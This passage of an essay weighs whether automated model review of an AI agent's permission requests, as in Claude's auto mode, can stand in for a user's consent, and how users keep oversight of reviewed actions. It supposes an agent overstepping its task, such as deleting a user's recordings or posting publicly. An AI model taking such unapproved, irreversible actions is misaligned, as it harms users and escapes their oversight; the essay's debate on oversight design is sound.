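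Critics can reply that people consent to a particular thing as it is described to them, but under automated review nobody describes it to the user. The comparison with a lawyer is also too generous to the software, because a lawyer has a duty of loyalty, can ask what the client would prefer, and may have to pay for a mistake. The same company typically builds both the agent and the reviewer, and decides what counts as risky. Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf", which suggests that the user no longer makes them.

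The critics are right that the model's approval is not the user's consent, but it doesn't have to be. Automated review can be understood as an estimate of whether each action falls within the permission Priya gave when she set the task. If the review lets the agent delete her recordings, that is still overreach, and she hasn't consented to the deletion by using the review. Similarly, a homeowner who hires a guard to admit only welcome visitors has not consented to a burglary if the guard mistakenly lets a burglar in.

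On this view, delegation leaves her original consent intact but takes away her chance to refuse each act. That loss matters if she would have used the chance, but it is small if she would have pressed "Allow" without reading. She can often put things right after a reversible action, but not after a public post or a deletion without a backup, so it makes sense for her to keep those decisions. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

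The argument also depends on her having chosen to delegate. A default applies to people who have never opened the menu, and many of them may not know that a model reviews anything. They consented to the tasks they gave the agent, but they did not choose who checks its work. Telling them about the change helps only if they notice, and even then they have not been asked to agree. Anthropic could ask each person once, in plain words, whether they want to approve actions themselves or leave this to a model. This would add only one prompt, and the answer would affect thousands of later decisions.

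Someone who delegates decisions also needs a way to take them back. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that a person overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for challenging what went wrong. A Claude user can intervene by switching to manual approval. Providing enough information is harder, because a list of a thousand permitted actions is no easier to read than a thousand prompts. A short list of the purchases, messages and deletions that the review allowed would be more useful. Each entry should be marked "allowed by automated review" so that nobody later mistakes it for something the user approved.
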